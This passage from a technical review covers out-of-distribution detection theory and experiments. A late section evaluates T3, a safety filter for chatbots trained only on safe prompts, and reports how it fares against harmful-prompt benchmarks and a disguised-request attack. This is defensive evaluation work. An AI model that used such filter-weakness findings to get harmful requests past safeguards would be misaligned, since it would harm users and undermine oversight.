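Sometimes the proxy is informative, because designers can judge whether their own anomalies will resemble it. The plain density score has a constant proxy. Another method corrects an image's density for how much a standard compression program can shrink the file, and its proxy is a distribution in which simple, compressible images are common. A third method divides the whole image's density by the density from a model that sees only small patches. Its proxy consists of images with realistic local texture but no realistic overall structure.

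The entropy of a classifier's probabilities, H(x), is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Zhang and Wischik give its proxy as q(x) ∝ exp(H(x)) p(x). This distribution is zero wherever p is zero, so it contains only inputs that could also be normal, and it leaves out a leaf that could never be an insect. Relative to p, it puts the most weight on insects that are hard to name. Zhang and Wischik say they know of no work on what this distribution looks like.

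The same trick works for almost any score s. Multiplying p(x) by exp(s(x)) and normalizing gives a proxy distribution q, and s is then the logarithm of the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x), up to a constant. The proxy isn't unique, because 2s ranks inputs exactly as s does but gives a different q. A proxy derived from the score therefore only redescribes the score. It would explain a detector's success only if someone showed independently that real anomalies are distributed like the proxy.

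Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, argue that the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores estimate only the ID density, which amounts to assuming uniform anomalies, and predict that a more realistic q should improve them. Their score for text is the distance to the nearest training examples minus half the distance to the nearest Wikipedia passages, which stand in for samples from q. Its FPR@95, averaged over four datasets, was 14.9%, compared with 17.4% for the better of the two original scores. This supports the argument, although they chose the factor of one half from five candidates, and the theory doesn't explain why Wikipedia should resemble the requests that a chatbot fails to recognise. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a similar substitution for finding unfamiliar objects pixel by pixel.

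### Training a classifier to estimate the ratio

*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) shows that a designer who has chosen q can use an ordinary two-class classifier instead of estimating two densities and dividing them.

They start from the idea that anomalies are not concentrated. To make this precise, they choose a known reference distribution μ and let h(x) be the density of normal data relative to μ. An input is anomalous if h(x) ≤ ρ, for some threshold ρ. They then turn the problem into classification. Normal data get the label 1 and a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ), while samples from μ get the label −1 and the remaining weight, ρ/(1 + ρ). In this mixture, the probability that x has the label 1 is

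h(x) / [h(x) + ρ],

which exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > ρ. The best possible classifier therefore draws its boundary exactly where the detector needs it. Steinwart and colleagues also prove that if a sequence of classifiers approaches the lowest possible error, the regions that they accept as normal approach the correct one, and the reverse is true as well.

If μ is the distribution of anomalies, then h is 1/r and the method carries out the Neyman-Pearson test. The weight on μ acts as the base rate when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If ρ = 1/99, for example, μ has a weight of 1% and the method flags inputs with a likelihood ratio of at least 99, as in the calculation above.

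Engineers were already generating artificial anomalies and training classifiers to reject them. The theorem specifies how to sample and weight these anomalies so that the procedure works. Designers can also use it to compare detectors without any real anomalies, by measuring each detector's classification error on fresh normal data and on samples from μ. Steinwart and colleagues say that no method was known for estimating the more direct measure of error, how much of the accepted region is wrong, and they doubt that one can exist.

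The assumptions are fairly mild. The designer has to know μ or be able to sample from it, the normal data must have a density relative to μ, and inputs on the boundary must have zero probability. But the theory doesn't include a method for choosing μ, and Steinwart and colleagues say explicitly that this choice is part of the definition of an anomaly. They note that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform μ.

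In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) do a similar analysis for deep networks trained with stand-in OOD images. They call two scores equivalent if both have the same AUROC for every pair of ID and OOD distributions, and prove that this happens exactly when one score is an increasing function of the other. They then work out what each training method would produce at its theoretical optimum.

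In the table, g(x) is the probability that x is ID rather than one of the stand-in images, m(x) is the probability of the most likely class given that x is ID, and K is the number of classes. Higher values here mean that x is more normal.

| Training method | Score | Value at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Two-class ID/OOD classifier | Probability of ID | g |
| Extra "background" class for stand-in images | 1 − probability of background | g |
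| Low energy for ID, high for stand-in images | Negative energy | A linear function of g |
| Extra "background" class for stand-in images | Top probability among known classes | g × m |
| Equal class probabilities for stand-in images | Top probability | g × (m − 1/K) + 1/K |

Unlike the last two, the first three are equivalent to the likelihood ratio, because g falls as r rises. The final row is the usual form of outlier exposure, a popular method that trains the classifier to make maximally uncertain predictions on the stand-in images.

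Suppose g is 0.9 for a stonefly that could equally well be either of two similar species, so m is 0.5. Suppose g is 0.5 for a leaf, but if it were an insect it would almost certainly be one particular species, so m is 0.95. The product of g and m is 0.45 for the stonefly and 0.475 for the leaf, so the fourth score wrongly ranks the stonefly as more anomalous. With 54 classes, outlier exposure also ranks them wrongly (0.45 against 0.48). The first three scores rank them correctly.

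Outlier exposure can still be a reasonable choice, because the likelihood ratio is the best score only if the stand-in images have the same distribution as later anomalies, and they normally don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues point out that including m makes a score less dependent on the choice of stand-in images.

Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested the methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found that they performed similarly when trained in the same way. This agrees with the proof for the equivalent scores, but the scores that the theory distinguishes also performed about the same. The theory therefore helps identify which differences between methods are superficial, but it was less useful for predicting which of the remaining differences would matter. Its equivalences also hold only at the optimum, and the paper warns that a real network may approach it arbitrarily slowly.

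Their analysis also gives one reason to distrust plain density scores. Ranking images by p(x) is equivalent to ranking them with a perfect classifier trained to separate ID images from uniform noise. A network that can tell stoneflies from noise may not have learned to tell them from leaves.

### Deriving a score from the features

Another group of theories begins with an assumption about the network's features. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start from the Gaussian assumptions behind the Mahalanobis score, add that all classes are equally common, and use the density of all the classes together. With dₖ² for the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of class k, their score, GEM, is

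s(x) = −log[exp(−d₁²/2) + … + exp(−d_K²/2)].

Under the assumptions, this is −log p of the features plus a constant. Morteza and Li define the ideal detector as one that thresholds this density, so GEM is ideal by their definition. They prove that the Mahalanobis score, which uses only the smallest distance, is not ideal.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) contains the opposite claim, that the Mahalanobis score is equivalent to the Neyman-Pearson test if features are Gaussian and anomalies are uniform. A small example shows that Morteza and Li are right. A single feature has two equally likely classes centred on −2 and 2, each with variance 1. The point 0 has a squared distance of 4 to both means, and the point 3.9 has a squared distance of 3.61 to the nearer one, so the Mahalanobis score ranks 0 as more anomalous. But both classes contribute to the density at 0, which is about 1.6 times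 the density at 3.9, so the likelihood ratio against uniform anomalies ranks 3.9 as more anomalous.

The correction has little practical effect. GEM and half the smallest squared distance differ by at most log K, which is 2.3 for ten classes, and they differ noticeably only for inputs that are about equally close to several classes. The theory predicted that GEM would improve on the Mahalanobis score, but on CIFAR-100 GEM had an AUROC of 82.67% and the Mahalanobis score 82.70%.

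Thresholding the ID density is optimal if anomalies are uniform in feature space, but Morteza and Li prove their performance guarantees for Gaussian anomalies with the same covariance as the classes. GEM is therefore not the best score under the assumption used in its own guarantees. The first stream in the insect example is a case with one class and one feature, where low density had an AUROC of 0.855 and the likelihood ratio 0.921. The guarantees also concern the difference between the average scores of ID and OOD inputs, so they don't directly provide a detection rate at a given threshold. The whole derivation depends on Gaussian features, which Sun and colleagues did not find in their networks.

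*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (Linderman, Chen and Linderman, 2025) offers a more natural source for q. It uses models in which an input may belong to a known class or start a new one, and the features of all classes follow a common pattern. The 54 known insect species then provide evidence about what a 55th might look like. The paper shows that the relative Mahalanobis score, a common variant that subtracts an input's distance to the training data as a whole, is formally related to such a model. It also derives more general scores, which help most when classes differ in the shape of their spread and have few examples each. This is closer to a usable prediction, because a designer can check both conditions in the training data. However, the approach works only for anomalies that resemble another class of the same kind, such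 as a new insect species, so it does not cover a leaf.

*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mondal, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the group's 2025 theory of feature shaping. Feature-shaping methods, such as ASH and ReAct, apply a simple function to each feature before the detector computes a score. ReAct, for example, caps large values. Researchers found most of these functions by trial and error.

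Mondal and colleagues instead look for the function that minimises a loss with two parts. The first part rewards a large difference between the distributions of shaped features for ID and OOD inputs, measured by the symmetrised Kullback-Leibler divergence (the average log-likelihood ratio on OOD inputs minus the average on ID inputs). Pushing the two distributions further apart could improve this part forever, so they add an "information bottleneck", which penalises information that the shaped feature keeps about the original feature, other than whether the input is OOD.

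Mondal and colleagues assume that the features are independent within the ID data and within the OOD data, and that each ID feature is Gaussian. They try several distributions for the OOD features and find the best function for each numerically. If the OOD features are also Gaussian, a strong bottleneck leads to a function that flattens out at large values, as in ReAct. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which produces extreme values more often, the best function also sets small values to zero, as in ASH. Mondal and colleagues suggest that the designers of ReAct and ASH unknowingly chose functions suited to these kinds of anomalies.

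The explanation depends on the loss as well as on the anomalies. In Mondal and colleagues' first Gaussian example, the ID and OOD features have means of −0.5 and 0.5 and the same standard deviation of 0.5. The log-likelihood ratio for each feature is then 4z, which is linear, and because the features are independent, the best possible detector adds these ratios up without cutting off large values. The Gaussian assumption alone therefore can't explain the flattening in ReAct, which comes from the bottleneck. Mondal and colleagues say that a stronger bottleneck helps on noisier OOD datasets.

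The theory led Mondal and colleagues to a new function, made of three straight segments, that can approximate the best shape for all the OOD distributions they considered. It ranked among the top three of 21 methods on every combination of dataset and network they tested. But the function has seven adjustable parameters, which they set by maximising AUROC on a validation set that includes OOD examples. The theory narrows the choice to a family of curves, but a designer still needs examples of anomalies to pick one.

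## Why is an accurate model of the training data not enough?

A designer who knows nothing about the anomalies can still fit a generative model to the normal data and flag any input that has a low density p(x) under that model. Bishop proposed this for neural networks in 1994. The method needs no labels or examples of anomalies, and a system can use it to avoid relying on its classifier for inputs unlike the training data. For a long time the obstacle seemed to be practical, since nobody could estimate the density of data as complicated as photographs.

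By 2018, several kinds of deep learning model could estimate an image's probability density. A normalizing flow applies a series of invertible functions that turn the image's pixel values into numbers that follow a simple bell curve, which lets the designer compute the density exactly. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder, a probabilistic kind of autoencoder, gives an approximate density.

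### The likelihood paradox

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a flow model, on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. Glow gave the house numbers a higher density, or likelihood, than the pictures it had trained on. The same happened when the model was trained on FashionMNIST, which contains pictures of clothes, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The figures below are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density.

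| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (SVHN) |
| FashionMNIST | 2.96 | 1.83 (MNIST) |

The gap was about one bit per pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the density of a typical house-number image was about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 image.

A Glow model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, also gave higher densities to the house numbers in SVHN than to faces. A Glow model trained on ImageNet gave SVHN much higher densities than ImageNet, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 modestly higher ones. PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders had the same problem on both pairs in the table, and averaging five Glow models didn't help. The effect was not symmetric, since a Glow model trained on SVHN correctly gave CIFAR-10 a lower density. Images of a single colour had the highest densities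 of all.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered the partial explanation that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that its pixel values have a similar average but vary less. Similarly, in the ecologist's second stream, the new species had the same average length as the known insects but half the spread. For a simplified version of Glow, they derived an approximation in which the dataset with less variance gets the higher density, whatever the network's weights. The approximation correctly predicted the order of the datasets' densities under the ImageNet model. Making images greyer, which reduces their variance, also raised their density.

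When there are many pixels, a small difference in spread is enough to make a density-based detector fail. Suppose the pixel values are independent and normally distributed, and the OOD values have 10% less variance. With a single value, a detector that flags low-density inputs has an AUROC of 0.48, barely below chance. With 3,072 values, its AUROC is about 0.002.

### Density depends on the coordinates

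Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfect density model would not be enough by itself to detect anomalies reliably.

Any input can be written in different coordinates. An image can be stored as a grid of pixel values or as a JPEG file, and a point can be given by its horizontal and vertical position or by a distance and an angle. If an invertible function turns one description into the other, no information is lost. Le Lan and Dinh therefore propose that, with unlimited data, whether an input counts as an anomaly should not depend on the coordinates.

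But density does depend on them, as the example of insects' lengths and weights showed. In one dimension, if z = f(x), the density of z is

p_Z(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f spreads points apart, the density falls, and where f pushes them together, it rises. Now let f be the cumulative probability F(x), the share of known insects shorter than x. The slope of F is p(x) itself, so

p_Z(z) = p(x) / p(x) = 1.

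Every insect now has the same density. If lengths follow the standard bell curve, an insect of average length has a density of 0.399 in the original coordinates, and one three standard deviations longer has a density of 0.0044, which is 90 times lower. In the new coordinates, their values are 0.5 and 0.9987, and both have a density of 1. A perfect density model of z would therefore give no basis for flagging either, although z describes exactly the same insects as x.

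The trick also works in many dimensions, by replacing each coordinate with its cumulative probability given the earlier ones. Le Lan and Dinh also show that a change of coordinates can make the density match almost any positive score s(x). In one dimension, a function with slope p(x)/s(x) does this. Requiring coordinates in which the data follow a familiar distribution, such as a bell curve, doesn't solve the problem. With two or more dimensions, an invertible map can always swap the densities of a chosen normal input and a chosen anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

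Le Lan and Dinh argue that even when nobody picks coordinates to sabotage a detector, there is no reason to expect them to suit it, since pixel values depend on how someone tuned the camera and processed the image. In their example, most pixels are shades of black and a few are white. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they fall within so small a range of colours that their density equals that of the black ones. The lowest density belongs to a particular dark grey that a viewer would hardly notice.

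The argument shows that density alone can't guarantee that a detector will detect anomalies. It doesn't show that pixel coordinates caused the failures of 2018, and researchers still disagree about the cause.

### Four explanations and their repairs

Each of the main explanations suggests a different repair, and each repair relies on something being true of the OOD inputs.

| Explanation | Repair | What must be true of OOD inputs |
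|---|---|---|
| Typical sets: the densest inputs are ones that almost never occur | Flag unusually high densities as well as low ones | Their densities differ from those of ID inputs |
| Complexity: simple images get high densities whatever they show | Subtract the image's compressed size | They are distributed roughly as a compression program predicts |
| Network bias: the network learns local pixel patterns | Model the features of a trained network instead of pixels | They differ from ID inputs in those features |
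| Estimation error: the model is wrong where it had no data | Estimate the density better | They lie where the true ID density is very low |

**Typical sets.** If each draw consists of 3,072 independent measurements that follow the standard bell curve, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to exp(−r²/2). It is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times as high at the centre as at a typical draw. But the volume of a thin shell at distance r is proportional to r³⁰⁷¹, which grows rapidly with distance. The probability that a draw lands in the shell is proportional to the product of the two, which is highest at r = √3071, or about 55.4. More than 99.9% of draws lie between 53 and 58, and draws near the centre practically never occur, even though the density is highest there.

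*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that house numbers are like the centre of this distribution. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generated anything like a house number, even though it assigned house numbers high density. The paper's test averages −log p(x) over a batch of inputs and flags the batch if that average is far from the training average in either direction. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of about 1%, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house numbers and all batches of ten.

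The test needs batches, which is a serious limitation for the stream survey because nobody can give the detector ten specimens known to come from the same unknown species. The test also fails when ID and OOD inputs have similar densities. Under a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, the densities of faces and CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value, and the test could not reliably distinguish faces from CIFAR-10 images even with large batches.

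Typicality tests also depend on the choice of coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh point out that in coordinates where every input has a density of 1, every input is exactly average, so the test accepts everything. Li and colleagues add that what counts as typical depends on what one measures. For a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, the centre point's distance from the centre is 0, which is very unusual, but the average of its coordinates is also 0, which is normal.

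**Complexity.** Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) noticed in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave single-colour images the highest density and random noise the lowest. To test whether simplicity was the reason, they averaged noise images over larger and larger blocks until only one colour was left, and the density rose at every step. Across datasets, the correlation between an image's compressed file size and its log density was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so file size alone would have been about as good a detector as the model.

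Their corrected score is

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x),

where L(x) is the compressed size and both terms are in bits per dimension. This is the compression-based correction mentioned earlier, which amounts to a likelihood ratio with the compressor's distribution in place of q. Here are the AUROCs for two models trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test images | Glow, density only | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, density only | PixelCNN++, corrected |
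|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.083 | 0.929 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.624 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.526 | 0.535 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.642 | 0.589 |
| CIFAR-10, new images | 0.564 | 0.618 | 0.506 | 0.514 |

The correction works very well on simple images but much less well on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, whose photographs are about as complex as those of CIFAR-10. We would expect this if the compressor stands in for q. The last row should be 0.5 because those images are ID, but Glow scores 0.618. Serrà and colleagues compared each test set with the training images, so this suggests that part of Glow's 0.736 on CIFAR-100 comes from distinguishing images it was trained on from new ones.

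**Network bias.** Polina Kirichenko and colleagues argued in 2020 that flows learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which is similar in most photographs, instead of what the picture shows. They found that the paradox eased when a flow modelled features from a trained network. The design of flows can't be the only cause, since PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders have the same problem. Li and colleagues also found it in a newer kind of model, a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet to generate images. They used the model's error in removing added noise as the anomaly score. The score worked reasonably well on iNaturalist photographs but failed badly on pictures of textures, which the model often restored accurately despite never having trained on them.

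Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the failure to estimation error in the models. If, as they assume, CIFAR-10 and house numbers don't overlap, then a model of CIFAR-10 that gives house numbers a high density is wrong, and typical sets aren't needed to explain the failure. Le Lan and Dinh object that even slight random noise in the images would make the density positive everywhere. This is true, but a positive density can still be tiny, so a perfect model of the pixels might well separate the two datasets.

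*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) describes some evidence for estimation error. Certain energy-based models, another type of generative model, give these OOD images lower densities, so the paradox depends on the model as well as the data. But the paper also found that these models' densities can be inaccurate for OOD inputs.

The disagreement can be made precise with an identity that Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, use. Let P be the ID distribution, Q the OOD distribution and M the model's distribution. Let H be entropy, the average of −log density, which is larger for more spread-out data. Let D(Q‖M) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over Q of the log of Q's density divided by M's. Then

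average log density of ID inputs − average log density of OOD inputs = H(Q) − H(P) + D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M).

For a perfect model, M = P and the last term is zero. OOD inputs then get the higher average exactly when H(P) − H(Q) is greater than D(Q‖P). In the ecologist's second stream, the entropy difference is 0.69 and the divergence is 0.32, so the paradox occurs even with a perfect model. If P and Q don't overlap, the divergence is infinite, and the paradox can occur only with a flawed model. Whether estimation error causes the paradox therefore depends on how much real datasets overlap.

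### Do better density models make better detectors?

Detection can improve even as a model fits the data less well, so estimation error is not the whole problem. Li and colleagues showed this using features from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They started with the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score and deliberately made it worse by moving its covariance step by step towards the identity matrix, which ignores how the features vary. With each step, the model fitted new ID data less well, but its AUROC on a set of OOD images rose.

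They also trained flows of different sizes on celebrity faces and used them to detect CIFAR-10 pictures. The worst-fitting flows were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, flows that fit better had a lower AUROC.

In the ecologist's first stream, where the new species was longer on average, the correct model of the known insects is not the best detector. Li and colleagues use the same pair of distributions and ask which bell curve N(μ, 1) would make the best detector if its density were the score. The correct model has μ = 0 and an AUROC of 0.855. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model fits the known insects worse and worse, but its ranking approaches a ranking by length, which has the best possible AUROC of 0.921.

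An accurate model can also capture differences that are irrelevant to the anomalies someone wants to detect. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds gives every dog a much higher anomaly score than every cat. Someone who wants to detect other animals needs a model that doesn't distinguish breeds, but choosing what to ignore requires some idea of what the anomalies will be.

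Flagging low densities works much better on tabular data, such as medical measurements or bank records. Kim and colleagues tested this with a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in a benchmark called ADBench. Its average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods they compared. The flow scored below 0.5 on only one dataset, where most of the other methods did too, and no method beat it by more than 0.17 on any dataset. However, they chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on these same datasets, so the results depend partly on labelled anomalies.

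Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a small image has 3,072 values. The researchers also prove that, under certain conditions, the paradox can get worse in proportion to the number of dimensions. They tested this by reducing images to fewer, roughly independent components. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and house numbers as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30. That is still worse than chance, so dimension isn't the only cause. When the two datasets were swapped, the same reduction lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.86. Extra dimensions seem to amplify the existing difference between the datasets, whether that helps or hurts detection.

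The second reason is that columns in a table are usually less closely related than neighbouring pixels. An engineer can check both conditions before building a detector, so this is one of the more usable findings about density, although it doesn't guarantee a detection rate.

### Typicality and the safety of language models

*Trust the Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to chatbots. Most safety filters learn from examples of harmful prompts, so new kinds of attack can get past them. The paper's system, T3, learns only from safe prompts (about 40,000) and flags anything unlike them.

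Nalisnick's test compares log densities with their average, whereas T3 uses statistics about nearby prompts. Three existing language models first turn each prompt into lists of numbers called embeddings. For each embedding, T3 computes four statistics, such as how many safe prompts have the new prompt among their close neighbours. It then fits a standard anomaly detector to the resulting 12 numbers for safe prompts. Ganguly and colleagues prove that the statistics differ on average between safe and harmful prompts when, for example, some harmful prompts fall outside the region that safe ones occupy, but the proofs don't supply a threshold.

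When T3 catches 95% of harmful prompts, it also flags 2.0% of safe ones on OffensEval and 3.5% on Davidson, two collections of offensive posts. The T3 paper compares these figures with 75.2% and 61.7% for DuoGuard, a filter it describes as the best baseline. But the commercial Perspective API had 51.7% and 10.7% in the same tests, so T3's advantage over it is still about 26-fold on OffensEval but only threefold on Davidson. Perspective also slightly outperformed T3 on a third collection, Civil Comments. Although T3 trained only on English, its AUROC varied by less than two points across 14 languages in one test.

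T3's results on attacks were mixed. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, it flagged 15.8% of safe prompts, compared with 66.5% for the best specialised filter. On BeaverTails and XSTest, T3's AUROCs were at most 0.73 and 0.68, while DuoGuard reached 0.85 and 0.84.

These tests may also overstate how well T3 recognises harm. The safe prompts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, while many of the harmful texts were social media posts. A detector could separate the two partly by style, and would then flag harmless posts too. Ganguly and colleagues tested one dataset in which the acceptable and rejected texts were very similar, sometimes differing by a single word, and the acceptable ones also contained profanity. Neither T3 nor any other method tested did better than chance on it. However, T3 had an AUROC of 0.98 against an attack that disguises harmful requests as a student's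 questions, so it can detect harmful requests that are not openly hostile.

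## What do detectors built on classifiers respond to?

Most detectors for images compute a score, such as the maximum logit, from a classifier already trained for another purpose. They don't model the training data. In 2021 Dietterich had no theory of why these scores work fairly well, but a year later he helped propose one.

### The familiarity hypothesis

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (2022), Dietterich and Guyer argue that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting that familiar features are absent, and only slightly by detecting that something new is present. The logit for class k is a weighted sum of the features:

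ℓₖ = w₁ₖz₁ + w₂ₖz₂ + …

Here zⱼ is the activation of feature j, and wⱼₖ is its weight for class k. Training produces features that respond to useful patterns, such as a stonefly's gills. A leaf has no gills or legs, so it activates few of these features and all the logits stay low, without the network needing a feature for leaves.

Dietterich and Guyer trained a network with 384 features on six CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on all ten. On average, images from the known classes had about 10 features with an activation above 1, compared with about 6 for the novel classes. When they plotted the features, the known classes formed clusters away from the centre, while most of the novel images lay near it. Outlier detectors are designed to find the opposite pattern. Dietterich reported in his 2024 talk that two standard outlier detectors did no better than guessing on features like these.

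The missing activity could have come from the background instead of the object, so Dietterich and Guyer ran a second experiment on photographs in which the objects had been outlined. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object and held out seven others as novel. In each test photograph they replaced the object with a heavily blurred copy and left the background sharp. If blurring changes a feature's activation, the feature must depend at least partly on the object. They called a feature a presence feature if blurring lowered its average activation for a class and an absence feature if blurring raised it. Each feature also has a positive or negative weight in the class's logit, which makes four types of feature.

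The last column of the table is for the novel image with the lowest maximum logit. It shows how much each type of feature lowered that logit, compared with an average image of the class the network chose.

| Type of feature | Weight | Activation when the object is blurred | Effect of blurring on the logit | Reduction for one novel image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive presence | Positive | Falls | Lowers it | 6.23 |
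| Negative absence | Negative | Rises | Lowers it | 1.11 |
| Negative presence | Negative | Falls | Raises it | 0.13 |
| Positive absence | Positive | Rises | Raises it | 0.05 |

Positive presence features, which are features of the object that normally count in favour of the class, caused 83% of the reduction and nearly all the variation in the score across the 857 novel images. These features were more active than average in the novel images with the highest logits, and the detector missed those objects because they looked familiar.

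### What the hypothesis predicts

If the hypothesis is right, the detector will accept an elephant with wings as an elephant, an example Dietterich gives in the 2024 talk. The head and trunk activate the usual features, and the wings don't affect the elephant logit. The detector will flag a half-hidden elephant because some of its familiar features are missing. Dietterich and Guyer used their blurred photographs as an extreme case of a hidden object. When they blurred the known objects but not the novel ones, the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

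A photograph that contains both a known insect and an unknown one should also pass, because the known insect activates all the features needed for its class. Dietterich and Guyer suggest first locating each object and then scoring the objects separately. A designer can anticipate these failures before building anything, which isn't possible with most scores.

If the hypothesis is right, training on additional classes should also help, because it creates more features. Dietterich and Guyer took ten CIFAR-100 classes as known and ten as novel. Training on the known classes alone gave an AUROC of 0.757, and adding the other 80 classes raised it to 0.886, although the score still used only the ten known logits. This test may favour the approach, since CIFAR-100's classes come in related groups of five and the 80 probably included close relatives of the novel classes. But an ecologist with labelled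 pictures of other insects could easily try this approach.

Dietterich and Guyer compare the need for varied training to a 1970 experiment on kittens. Kittens raised seeing only vertical stripes were later almost blind to horizontal lines, and vice versa.

Their remaining prediction was that the maximum logit would beat the Mahalanobis score. The Mahalanobis score measures distance the same way for every class, whereas each logit gives weight to the features that matter for its own class. The maximum logit won easily on all five of their tests, for example by 0.883 to 0.597 on CIFAR-10. But the nearest-neighbour score also treats all classes alike, and in the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark it beat the maximum logit on near OOD for CIFAR-10, though it lost on ImageNet. The nearest-neighbour score also scales every feature vector to length 1, which removes any difference in total activation, so low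 total activation can't be the only useful signal in the features.

### Where the signal is lost

A detector can miss an anomaly because the network has discarded the information that distinguishes it, or because the features still contain that information but the score doesn't use it. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) separated these two causes.

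In the comparison from Dietterich's 2021 talk, a program trained on labelled anomalies beat the maximum logit on the same features. Garrepalli calls this program, a large collection of decision trees, an "oracle". The gap between the oracle and the maximum logit shows how much signal the maximum logit misses. To find out how much information the classifier had discarded, Garrepalli retrained it on all the classes, including the novel ones, and trained a new oracle on its features. Any improvement over the first oracle comes from information that the original classifier discarded but that a network of the same design could keep.

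| AUROC | CIFAR-10 (6 known classes, 4 novel) | CIFAR-100 (80 known, 20 novel) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | 0.776 | 0.717 |
| Oracle, original features | 0.905 | 0.789 |
| Oracle, features trained on all classes | 0.987 | 0.809 |

On CIFAR-10, the maximum logit falls 0.224 short of a perfect AUROC. Of this shortfall, 0.129 comes from information in the network that the score doesn't use, and 0.082 from information the network discarded. On CIFAR-100 these parts are 0.072 and 0.020, and a gap of 0.191 remains even after the network has trained on the novel classes. One likely reason is that the CIFAR-100 classifier was only about 56% accurate, so it often confused the known classes too. Garrepalli also suggests that detection gets harder as the number of known classes grows, because a novel object is then more likely to share features with one of them. The familiarity hypothesis implies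 the same.

Garrepalli also trained a hybrid network to reconstruct each picture as well as classify it, so that it would discard less information. On CIFAR-10, the oracle's AUROC rose from 0.905 to 0.983, but the maximum logit's rose only from 0.776 to 0.787. The hybrid features contained much more information about novelty, but the maximum logit captured almost none of the additional information. In his 2021 talk, Dietterich warned that they had used labelled test data to choose the weight on reconstruction, so even these gains may be too optimistic.

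The oracle's performance is a lower limit on the information in the features, because another program might extract more. Garrepalli treats it as an upper limit on what a better score could achieve. On the same hybrid features, the first oracle reached 0.983, while a second oracle that also had to identify the known classes reached only 0.851.

### Distance and uncertainty are different from unfamiliarity

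Li and colleagues argue that a better score cannot fix the problem, because a classifier trained only on ID classes may never learn what separates them from everything else. They trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then tested it on dogs. Training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. A smaller network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

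These are extreme cases, because a network with only two or three classes needs to make few distinctions. Li and colleagues therefore also tested networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. For each network, they trained an oracle, this time a linear classifier, to separate ID from OOD features. They call the oracle's remaining error irreducible, meaning no detector that uses those features could avoid it. Even for the largest version of DINOv2, a model pretrained on a huge collection of internet images, this error was over 5% on ImageNet-OOD, a test set of classes outside the 1,000.

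"Irreducible" is too strong a word for the 5% error. The oracle used only the last layer and, being linear, could only draw a flat boundary between the two groups. Dietterich had already noted in 2021 that linear models cannot easily use the information about anomalies in such features. The 5% is the error of one kind of detector with an unrealistic advantage, and a more flexible detector with the same advantage might do better.

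Their second criticism is that even when the features contain the necessary information, a distance score includes many directions in feature space that are irrelevant to the anomalies at hand, and these add noise. Li and colleagues reduced the features to between 32 and 256 directions, choosing the number that worked best for each OOD dataset. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist photographs. A designer who doesn't know what the anomalies will be can't tell which directions to keep.

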